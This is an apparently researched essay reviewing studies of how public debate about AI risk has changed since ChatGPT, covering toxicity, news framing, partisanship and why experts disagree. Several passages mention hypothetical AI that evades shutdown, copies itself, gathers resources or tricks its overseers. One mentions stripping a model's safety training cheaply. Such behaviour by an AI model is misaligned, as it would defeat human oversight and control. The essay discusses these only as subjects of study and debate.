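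A post counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. Harsh criticism of an AI system or company did not count unless it became insulting. Three of the researchers labeled 766 posts by hand and used them to test ten automatic detectors. The best was GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, whose agreement with the human labels was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It missed 24 of the 112 toxic posts, often because they were sarcastic, and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the conflict communities, but the model flagged too many posts in the general communities, so the real gap between the two groups is probably wider than reported.

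In the conflict communities, 24.3% of posts were toxic in 2023 and 30.3% in 2024. After that there was no clear trend, and the monthly rate stayed between 26.7% and 35.2%. In the general communities the rate was below 8% in every month. Even big controversies made little difference. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator, people used it to imitate the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli, and posts in the conflict communities rose by 141% in a month. But the toxic share stayed between 28.4% and 32.1% from February to April.

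The share of toxic posts in these communities therefore rose once, by about six percentage points, but people may not have become ruder. Toxicity varied widely between communities. In DefendingAIArt, the largest pro-AI community, 37.2% of posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI communities together. If a more toxic community grew faster than the others in 2024, the overall share would have risen even if nobody's behaviour changed. The researchers don't break the rise down by community, so we can't tell whether this happened.

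Neither side was clearly ruder. The overall toxicity rates were 35.6% in pro-AI communities, 29.1% in anti-AI ones and 24.7% in mixed ones, but the differences were not statistically significant when each community was counted as a single observation. In pro-AI communities, 67.2% of toxic posts attacked people who oppose AI, while 46.5% of those in anti-AI communities attacked people who support it, although some of the smaller anti-AI communities mostly insulted AI systems. In general AI communities, 67.5% of toxic posts attacked AI systems and companies. The communities in conflict over AI therefore look like a case of affective polarization.

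Both sides also seem to prefer excluding their opponents to answering them. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI community announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that usually did it were down. In 2026 a member of a pro-AI community asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI groups. Some users called for coordinated voting or reported the other side's posts to Reddit. The researchers found only a couple of dozen posts about harassment or pressure of this kind in the pro-AI and anti-AI communities, though their search was poor at finding posts that didn't name a tool.

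Only 11.4% of the 175,246 accounts in the data ever posted something toxic. But 73.3% of accounts posted just once, so a reader who visits every day will mostly remember the accounts that post regularly.

These findings are limited evidence about the debate over AI risk, because most of these communities argue about AI art and other machine-made content, not about catastrophe. The researchers did not count topics, but the names of the communities give a rough idea. The five with "art" or "artist" in their names supplied 37% of the conflict posts analysed, and AIDangers supplied about 2%. The researchers considered ControlProblem, a community about keeping advanced AI under control, but left it out because its scope was too narrow for their general group. The study therefore measures the tone of arguments largely about present harms, such as companies training image generators on artists'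 work without permission. Arguments about extinction may be more or less polite. The toxicity figures also cover only posts, although much of the arguing on Reddit happens in the comments.

### A ruder average without ruder communities

The growth of the conflict communities matters more for the overall tone than the rise in their toxicity. They had 124 posts with enough text to analyse in January 2023 and 4,712 in January 2026. One of them, antiai, began only in March 2025 but accounts for more than a third of all the conflict posts in the study.

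A simple calculation shows how much this could change what a reader sees. Suppose that toxicity stayed at 30% in the conflict communities and 4.4% in the general ones, and that the general communities always had 6,370 posts a month, their average over the study.

| | January 2023 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts in conflict communities | 124 | 4,712 |
| Toxic, at 30% | 37 | 1,414 |
| Posts in general communities | 6,370 | 6,370 |
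| Toxic, at 4.4% | 280 | 280 |
| All posts | 6,494 | 11,082 |
| All toxic posts | 317 | 1,694 |
| Toxic share of all posts | 4.9% | 15.3% |

The share of toxic posts tripled solely because the mix of communities changed, with conflict communities growing from 2% of the posts at the start to 43% at the end.

If the toxicity rate in the conflict communities had stayed at its 2023 level of 24.3%, the overall share would still have risen from 4.8% to 12.9%. Most of the increase therefore came from the growth of those communities, and the rise in toxicity within them added two or three percentage points.

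The exact figures depend on the assumption that the general communities had the same number of posts every month, which they did not. If their traffic had doubled by January 2026, the final share would be 11.3% instead of 15.3%. The calculation also covers only 25 communities, 21 of which the researchers picked because they were about the conflict, so it isn't an estimate for Reddit as a whole. It also measures communities rather than individual people. Someone who was polite in the ChatGPT community in 2023 may have joined antiai in 2025 and started insulting strangers, becoming ruder even if the average in both communities stayed the same.

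Still, the example shows how two people can honestly disagree about whether debate has declined. Someone who has spent three years in one community may have noticed no change since 2024, while someone who searches the whole site for "AI" every January will have found much more abuse each time. The same could easily be true of the wider argument about AI risk, but nobody has the figures to check.

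### LessWrong after ChatGPT

Reddit doesn't show what happened to the older, more specialist argument. LessWrong, the forum that Yudkowsky founded, is a better place to look, because people there have discussed the possibility of AI destroying humanity for well over a decade. Its posts can run to more than 20 pages. Moderators read each newcomer's first contribution before it appears, and votes from established members count for more. These conditions should make LessWrong the place where careful argument about AI risk was most likely to survive after 2022.

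Researchers examined 884 LessWrong posts about AI risk from the year before ChatGPT's release and the year after. They first read closely and found two ways of discussing danger. In abstract posts, writers reasoned from first principles about future machines, such as one that turns everything into paperclips because somebody gave it the wrong goal. In tangible posts, they discussed what people could do with existing systems. One such post reported that a single graphics processor and less than $200 were enough to strip the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had released to the public.

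The researchers then wrote 32 typical sentences of each kind and had a program measure which set each post resembled more. On 40 test posts, the program matched the readers' agreed verdict 85% of the time. Two readers working separately agreed about 80% of the time, so the program did about as well as a person could. After ChatGPT's release, the share of posts closer to the tangible set rose from 28.5% to 39.5%. A shift also appeared under a stricter method that dropped unclear posts. A smaller shift in the same direction followed GPT-4's release in March 2023, but it disappeared when the researchers counted only the clearest posts.

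This shift is somewhat encouraging for the depth of the debate, because a sceptic can test a claim about what $200 can do to Llama 2 but often can't test one about a future superintelligence. But the program measured what each post was about, not how well it was argued, and a post about malware can still be lazy. The shift also didn't bring LessWrong much closer to the AI ethics camp, because the tangible dangers were mostly criminals or terrorists misusing AI, rather than unfair hiring or surveillance.

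The researchers also looked for a split into camps and didn't find one. By their loosest measure, 94% of authors had written posts of both kinds. That number is hard to interpret, because the sample had about two posts per author and this measure included posts that the program could barely classify. Among the clearest posts, only 2.3% of authors had written both kinds, but most authors would have had too few of these posts to show any overlap. The safest conclusion is that most posts mixed the two styles, so the people writing them were not divided into separate groups. The data stop in November 2023 and can't show whether this lasted.

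### More warnings in the news

Alarm about AI was already growing in the press before 2016, though most coverage stayed optimistic. ChatGPT's release quickly changed that balance. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The articles covered the six months before and after the release, from the end of May 2022 to the end of May 2023. The average number published each month rose from 132 before the release to 842 after it.

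The researchers wanted to measure more than how often the word "risk" appeared, so they used frame semantics, which links certain words to a type of situation and the roles in it. "Warning", for example, implies someone who gives the warning and something they warn about. A program marked these situations in 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The researchers then picked out the situations involving danger, crime, weapons and deception, and compared how common they were before and after.

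Scenes of warning became up to three times as common relative to other scenes, while the share of articles with at least one danger scene rose only from 37.7% to 44.8%. So danger was already a normal part of AI coverage, and reports of people warning about it grew fastest. Quotations and mentions of leaders also became more common, which is consistent with more reporting of warnings.

Two of the researchers also read 400 of the sentences that mentioned both AI and danger, half from each period. In the sentences from before ChatGPT, AI often helped against the danger or had no clear part in it. The first reader judged AI to be the source of danger in 35% of the early sentences and 64% of the later ones; the second reader's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

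Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that coverage became more alarmist, partly because of unspecified worry. Among sentences about the dangers of AI, the share describing very broad or unnamed threats roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. This looks like a loss of depth, because readers can't weigh "the risks of AI" if a newspaper doesn't say which risks it means.

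Sentences about specific threats also became more common. Their share (all sentences in which AI was the danger, minus the vague ones) rose from 22% before ChatGPT to 36% after by the first reader's count, and from 15% to 37% by the second's. Reporters wrote about cheating in exams, more convincing email fraud and the effects of chatbots on mental health. Among sentences that presented AI as dangerous, the vague share rose from 37% to 44% by one reader's count and fell from 52% to 45% by the other's. The evidence therefore shows that vague warnings became more common, but not that the typical warning became vaguer.

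The readers also saw each sentence without the rest of its article. "Experts have warned about the dangers of AI" looks empty on its own, but the next sentence may list the dangers. Some of the change in tone could also come from outlets that had hardly covered AI before and had their own way of writing about it. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before ChatGPT, and the Indian sites' coverage grew about tenfold. The year also ended just as the extinction statement came out, so it covers that spring's open letters but nothing later.

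Opinion pages are a better place to look for reasoning, since their writers are supposed to argue for something. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. Three academics recorded each piece's topic and whether its main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. They did not count passing mentions of danger.

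Short-term risk was central to 31 pieces and long-term risk to 11, while 32 had no central argument about risk. The number of pieces rose sharply from January 2023. Those about short-term risk increased most, and those about long-term risk only modestly. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and four of those were by the same mathematician. Politicians and computer scientists wrote none. Thirteen of the computer scientists' 15 classified contributions concerned short-term risk, such as the unreliability of police facial recognition.

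The researchers suggest that the Swedish debate became more substantive and more concerned with risk. Their figures support only the claim about risk. The claim about substance is a reasonable guess, but they did not score how well anyone justified a claim or answered an objection. With 74 articles, one prolific mathematician can shift the results. The readers also divided the articles among themselves, so there is no check on whether they would have agreed.

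In the first six to twelve months after ChatGPT's release, LessWrong, the English-language news sites and the Swedish opinion pages all gave more space to concrete dangers from existing systems. In these three very different places, talk of extinction did not crowd out discussion of such dangers, as critics in 2023 feared it would.

### Different risks for different readers

A debate can become more detailed and still be harder to follow if its participants no longer mean the same thing by "risk". In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared news coverage in six countries and across the American political spectrum. They gathered 31,252 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize every AI harm described in them. It found 36,793 harms in 12,385 of the articles. The model then sorted the harms into seven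 types, and on a sample of 300 its choices closely matched the researchers'.

The emphasis differed between countries. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles, 37.3% of the American ones and 25.1% of the Israeli ones. Deliberate misuse of AI, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, appeared in 38.6% of Australian articles and 31.1% of American ones. These differences are not a fault, since South Africans, for example, may have good reason to worry more about inequality.

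For American outlets, the researchers used political bias ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each type of harm in the outlets at either end of the scale.

| Type of harm | Left outlets | Right outlets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic, social and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Deliberate misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
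| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

In the row on discrimination, left-wing and right-wing outlets were describing different victims. This helps explain the result, which may be surprising because Americans usually think of discrimination as a concern of the left. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her because a facial recognition system had matched her to a carjacker. Right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT's answers were biased against conservatives. On misuse, some right-wing outlets feared that the government would "make AI woke", while some left-wing outlets feared that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories about voting.

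Even the similar figures for misinformation hide some of this. Both sides worried that AI-made falsehoods would damage democracy, but a reader of either side could conclude that the other would be responsible. A legislator who proposed a law against "AI bias" or "AI misinformation" might have everyone's support at first, then lose some of it when people read how the law defined the term.

Allaham and colleagues found less politicized language about failures of AI systems themselves, which include loss of control. Left-wing outlets still tended to stress that chatbots were unreliable and their safeguards crude, while right-wing ones stressed mass harm or extinction. That is nearly the reverse of what one might expect from the quarrel over "woke" AI, and it suggests that in late 2024 catastrophic risk was not yet identified with one party, at least in the press.

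These results can't show that coverage became more politicized, because the researchers combined almost three years of articles. They give examples of partisan language but don't count how common it was. The outlets rated left or right supplied only about 18% of the American articles. Most of the rest came from outlets that the website rates slightly left or slightly right of centre, and those differed much less. Allaham and colleagues note that an earlier study of British headlines about ChatGPT found no strong polarization. The study is also only limited evidence about the depth of debate. It shows that readers hear about different harms but doesn't assess how well anyone argues that the harms are real.

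### How nuance gets lost

Debate might become shallower as it grows partly because complicated positions don't spread easily. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets by computer. They also did 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023, interviewing 13 people in both years.

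The study found three recurring arguments in its material. People disagreed about whether humans should build AI by writing down rules or by letting it learn from data, whether an AI system is more like a tool or a colleague, and whether development should slow down or speed up. On the pace of development, interviewees who took up the moral question tended to stress either the benefits or the risks, rather than both. Others wouldn't take it up, including one who said in 2021 that he already had his ethics covered and another who said in 2023 that he switched off as soon as he heard a word like "catastrophic".

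Anthis and colleagues think that people have to simplify because AI changes quickly and they are busy, so they keep the part of a message that fits what they already believe. If a campaigner says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate it strictly, an investor may remember only that it is coming, and invest in it. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Sam Altman, who has credited Yudkowsky with a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

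This is a plausible account of how a debate could lose depth without anyone arguing in bad faith, but it is weak evidence of a decline. The study did not compare how one-sided people were in 2021 and 2023, and Musk and Ng were already trading one-sided slogans years earlier. The interviewees came from LinkedIn events about AI, and one researcher coded all the interviews. If the process works as described, though, it should get stronger as the audience grows, because a larger audience includes more people with little time for the details.

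### What nobody has measured

The largest gap is that none of these studies checked whether what people said about AI was true. The closest is a side result from Ryazanov and colleagues, who counted sentences that described AI as doing something human, such as thinking or speaking. These fell from 3.22% of the sentences about AI to 2.33% after ChatGPT's release, which could mean that writers became a little more careful, or that they were writing more about chief executives and regulation and less about what the machines do. A proper check would compare factual claims from each year with what experts knew at the time, but for forecasts of catastrophe there may be no answer to compare them with.

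There is also no series of Discourse Quality Index scores for debate about AI risk, in any legislature, newspaper or forum. Cost used to be a good excuse for this, but it is a weaker one now that Li and colleagues have done such scoring with a language model anyone can download. A researcher could take every legislative hearing on AI since 2016, score the speeches by category and have people check a sample.

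The index would first need adapting. Shizgal and colleagues point out that it leaves out clarifying questions, and good legislators spend much of an AI hearing asking experts to explain things. If members of Congress had gone from making confused speeches in 2018 to asking sharp questions in 2026, the index would miss much of the improvement. The researcher would also have to separate members who served throughout from those who arrived later, because a change in membership could otherwise look like a change in behaviour.

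Even such a series would probably leave out X, formerly Twitter, where several of the quarrels among AI's factions took place. The tweets collected by Anthis and colleagues stop in April 2023, because the company then closed the service academics had used to download them. People who say the debate has become unbearable may well be thinking of X, and they could be right.

| Part of the debate | What the figures show | Direction | Main reason for doubt |
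| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone within Reddit's conflict communities | 24.3% of posts toxic in 2023, 30.3% in 2024, then steady | Worse, then flat | Mostly about AI art; leaves out comments |
| Tone across conflict and general communities | About 4.9% toxic in January 2023, 15.3% in January 2026 | Worse | A calculation that assumes fixed rates and steady general traffic |
| Depth on LessWrong | Posts closer to tangible dangers up from 28.5% to 39.5% | Probably better | Measures topic, not reasoning; stops in 2023 |
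| Depth in the news: specific dangers | Up from 22% to 36% of danger sentences (second reader: 15% to 37%) | Better | Single sentences without context; stops in May 2023 |
| Depth in the news: vague dangers | Up from 13% to 28% of danger sentences (second reader: 16% to 30.5%) | Worse | Same; vague warnings grew about as fast as warnings in general |
| Depth in Swedish opinion pieces | More pieces, especially on short-term risk | Unclear | Only 74 pieces; nobody scored the arguments |
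| Shared meaning of "risk" in American news | Left and right outlets describe different harms and victims | Unknown | One combined picture of 2022 to 2024 |
| Accuracy of claims about AI risk | No series | Not measured | |
| How often people answer their opponents' arguments | No series | Not measured | |
| Discourse Quality Index scores for debate on AI risk | No series | Not measured | |

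## Why do experts still disagree after years of argument?

Specialists who have argued courteously for years still disagree about whether AI could wipe out humanity, so rudeness can't explain their disagreement. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. One side may not have understood the other's arguments, in which case more discussion should help.

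### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who work on AI. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Their beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems will have no goals of their own, we can always switch them off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to think advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves.

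Field also asked how well people knew certain terms from safety research, including instrumental convergence. This is the name for the point in Bostrom's book that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to stay switched on and gather resources. Only 21% of participants knew the term well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which doesn't match the survey's own data.)

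Among people who knew the term, 29% thought that future AI would be a mere tool, compared with 41% of the others. Field suspects that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but the evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with the term explained only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and worried people may read more about safety. Many participants also held the idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop self-preservation drives. Field also had participants read a short passage, which for most of them was a warning about dangerous technology, but their opinions hardly changed.

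### Eight weeks of organized argument

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report a much stronger test than one short passage. Their organization, the Forecasting Research Institute, held a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, failed to persuade each other about extinction. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments, so in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out where they disagree and what would change their minds.

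The 11 "concerned" participants were mostly AI safety researchers and other specialists. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, where each had to summarize the other's view. Moderators stepped in when a discussion became combative.

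The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. By the end, the median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fallen from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after GPT-4.

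By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. One sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, even complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" while playing the part of the other side. A few participants still felt misunderstood, but it seems unlikely that another eight weeks would have closed a gap of 20 percentage points.

The organizers picked people who strongly disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the concerned group. Most of the sceptics were experts in forecasting, not AI, so the project can't show how two typical AI researchers would respond to each other. People in other fields also often finish such projects without clearly changing their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had tried adversarial collaboration, found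 that about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

### What would have moved them

The participants and organizers came up with about 250 events that might shift people's estimates, and the participants made forecasts for the most promising ones. The table shows the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 if each event did or did not happen by 2030. Participants gave the "if yes" figures, and the researchers calculated the others from them.

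| Event by 2030 | Concerned, if yes | Concerned, if no | Sceptics, if yes | Sceptics, if no |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 28% | 16.7% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Three of five named safety researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 32.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
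| Most people who have thought carefully about it accept a theoretical way to keep AI's goals safe | 2% | 23.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 40% | 18.9% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| The US government requires tests before release | 21% | 21% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics looked to other superforecasters, while the concerned group looked to safety researchers. One sceptic, Gus, saw little reason to follow the safety researchers when they changed their minds if their current reasoning was unconvincing. Relying on trusted colleagues may be sensible, since a change of mind by one of them is a sign that good new evidence exists. But it also means that news can change minds in one group without affecting the other.

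Some common subjects of public debate turned out to have almost no bearing on what divides the experts. The median person in both groups would not have changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe after learning whether AI risk had become a party issue, whether American economic growth had averaged 4%, or whether the government had required testing.

### One piece of evidence, two estimates

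The most useful question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. Blake gave this a 15% chance, and Yael, a concerned participant, gave it 31.5%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
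| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will both accept the report and become more worried, but the gap between them will widen to 30.3 points. If the evaluators find nothing, the gap will shrink to 19.2 points, mostly because Yael will become a little less worried. The researchers combined the two people's forecasts into a 22% chance of a positive finding, which makes the expected gap about 21.6 points. Answering one of the best questions anyone could think of would therefore remove about one point of disagreement on average.

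The gap between Blake's and Yael's starting estimates is a bigger problem than Blake's smaller response to the evidence. A positive finding would multiply Yael's odds of catastrophe by about 1.5. If Blake treated the finding as equally strong evidence, Blake's estimate would rise only from 0.2% to 0.3%. It would take about 13 independent findings of that strength to raise Blake's estimate to Yael's current one.

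Experts start from different positions because they disagree about what should count as evidence. Blake thought that the concerned side relied on theories with little bearing on reality, and compared their fears to the Y2K bug, the computer fault that people expected to cause chaos in 2000. Yael thought that keeping AI's goals safe looked very hard, that getting countries to cooperate looked hard too, and that humanity would need many things to go right. A 2030 laboratory report on what AI can do would not settle whether institutions will cope with it over the following 70 years.

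Other participants split along similar lines. Sceptics tended to start from how slowly the world usually changes. Concerned participants started from the large animals that died out on most continents after humans, a cleverer species, arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, but neither is close enough to AI to rule out the other. The assumption of slow change has been wrong at least once, though. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025.

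Much of the dispute is about when disaster might come. The institute asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, which included AI causing extinction, killing half the population or making life miserable for most people. These are the median answers:

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
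| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

Concerned participants and sceptics made fairly similar forecasts over a thousand years, and both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected it in 2450. Many participants acknowledged that nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over such periods, so neither side can cite one to persuade the other.

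### Causes and forecasts

The collaboration involved only 22 people, but a very different study found a similar pattern. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI from 2018 to March 2026. The study used language models to break each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and its premises, then sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. It compared every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one to find where the reasoning became incompatible.

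LeCun and Yampolskiy both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up and whether people could recover from its failures. LeCun argued that defences have always followed new technologies, and that a personal AI assistant would block manipulative AI much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would need software that never has a bug, and argued that people would get no second chance.

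Across all the pairs, 40% of the basic disagreements were over claims about causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts and 11% over values. Current facts had a much larger share of the premises, at 39%. Arguments about AI companions were different because people also disagreed about what counts as a real relationship.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Many of the people compared had never spoken to each other, and in a real conversation they might have resolved some disagreements and found new ones. Speakers also left 42.5% of their value judgments unstated, so the models had to infer them. The guests of one technology podcast are also a narrow group. Bristow and colleagues, who compared the safety and ethics camps, gave values a larger role. Even so, two very different methods both traced the disagreement over extinction mainly to differing views on causes and forecasts.

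If that is right, it helps explain why the debate repeats itself. Unlike a disputed fact about a current system, a forecast of what AI will do in 2060 can't be checked yet, so the next panel can repeat it. Speakers also rarely say how likely they think the risk is. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger complained that participants in congressional hearings and workshops assume the risk is large enough to matter but hardly ever state the belief they are starting from. A listener may then think a speaker who puts the risk at 1% agrees with one who puts it at 50%, and nobody can check later whether either has changed their estimate.

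### The sceptical case in public

The public often hears a simpler case against existential risk than the one the superforecasters made. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out that scholars have written books and papers on the danger, while their critics mostly answer in interviews, opinion pieces and social media posts. They cite a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon as an exception, but found hardly any other rigorous statements of the opposing position. This may be another cause of repetition, because someone giving an interview can start from the beginning each time, without addressing earlier replies as a journal article usually must.

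Swoboda and colleagues rewrote three popular arguments as premises and conclusions to test them. They found one, the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, largely unsupported. They suspect that ChatGPT caused both the rush of investment and the rise in worry, so the worry needn't have caused the investment.

Another argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should deal with those failings and needn't put much effort into scenarios about superintelligence. But several research teams could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. If that counts as a human failing, so does every technological disaster, and the argument doesn't help us decide what to do. We would also have to study the disaster scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

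The last argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is simple: "don't build one." Others add that people could refuse to give it weapons, keep control of its electricity or turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can intervene before anyone builds a superintelligence, and note that the 2023 letter asking for a pause was one attempt. They doubt that later attempts would work, because a superintelligence could trick or persuade the people in charge.

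That reply is weak partly because it defines superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion. Many sceptics doubt that such a system will appear before people have time to learn from weaker ones. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized the pause letter. And because the review chose arguments for their popularity, it leaves out some of the better ones. The sceptics in the collaboration argued that killing every human is extremely difficult, that AI would first need great advances in robotics, and that businesses take years to adopt new technology.

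### Who has to prove what?

Many sceptics would say they don't owe anyone a worked-out theory of why AI is safe, because the burden of proof lies with the people predicting a catastrophe that has never happened. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that the claim that AI could get out of control and destroy humanity was "very unlikely and speculative". One of Field's respondents complained that the warning contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

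This demand is reasonable because a story with many steps can sound convincing even when it is improbable. If a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 3%. But at 90% each, the chance is about 59%, so the number of steps alone doesn't show that a catastrophe is unlikely. Concerned participants in the collaboration also made the reverse argument, that survival requires many things to go right. Each side can therefore treat its own view as the default and ask the other for proof.

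The standard of proof should depend on the policy being proposed. It makes sense to want much stronger evidence for a worldwide ban on advanced AI than for a rule that companies test their models. Several sceptics in the collaboration were worried even by their own low estimates of the risk. One thought that a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high". Even if the sceptics won the argument about the burden of proof, that would not show that governments should do nothing.

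### What a staged debate can settle

On 22 June 2023, four prominent researchers debated in front of a Toronto audience whether AI research and development "poses an existential threat". According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, while LeCun and Mitchell argued that it doesn't. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion, and 92% said they might change their minds. Afterwards, agreement had fallen a few points to the low sixties, which counts as a win for LeCun and Mitchell by the event's usual standard.

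The result of the audience vote means very little. The voting system failed in the hall, so people had to vote later by email, and those who did may not have been typical of the audience. Even a perfect count would have been hard to interpret, because the larger side loses more people when the same share of each side switches. If 12% of each side had switched, agreement would have fallen from 67% to 63% even though the teams were equally persuasive.

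The motion also obscured what the speakers disagreed about. LeCun thought machines smarter than people were possible but that engineers would keep them under control, while Mitchell thought such machines were a long way off. Someone who voted against the motion could hold either view, and someone who voted for it could think the risk was 1% or 50%. With six minutes each for opening statements and about 40 minutes of open discussion, the speakers couldn't have worked through these differences. A debate like this can introduce the arguments to thousands of people and make each speaker face a live opponent, but it can't establish who is right about the next 50 years.

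In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development and, in one of two endings, kills nearly everyone. The same month, *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that change would be gradual. That November, members of both groups published a joint essay in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that nobody has solved the problem of making AI's goals safe, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments need to be able to track what AI companies are doing. They also agreed that if AI able to do everything people can do arrived soon, it would not be a normal technology. They still disagreed about whether it would arrive soon, but both sides supported audits and more openness from the companies without giving up their forecasts.

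## How did AI risk become a party matter?

The Asterisk essay describes practical steps its writers agreed on despite their opposite forecasts. In 2024, 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats in Congress also agreed on 85 recommendations about AI. But by 2026, among members of Congress with a public record on AI, most Republicans were enthusiastic about it and most Democrats were critical. Voters have divided more slowly, and on some questions hardly at all.

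### How an elite cue works

Cues from political leaders matter most when an issue is new. A voter who has never wondered whether companies should submit AI models to outside testers will give a pollster an answer that is close to a guess. Suppose the president then says that testing would hand the lead to China, and a senator from the other party says that companies shouldn't grade their own products. When the voter eventually hears about this, they learn where the two parties stand but still know nothing about testing. They then adopt their own party's answer, and often find reasons for it afterwards.

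Following a leader can be sensible for someone who shares a senator's values and has no time to study AI, since copying the senator may work better than guessing. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a forum post by a writer who has researched cognitive biases, argues that people also drift toward beliefs that those around them will reward. Cues can also work in reverse, as when a voter opposes something because a politician they dislike supports it.

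*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that once an issue has polarized, people tend to adopt their party leaders' position and rely less on arguments about the issue.

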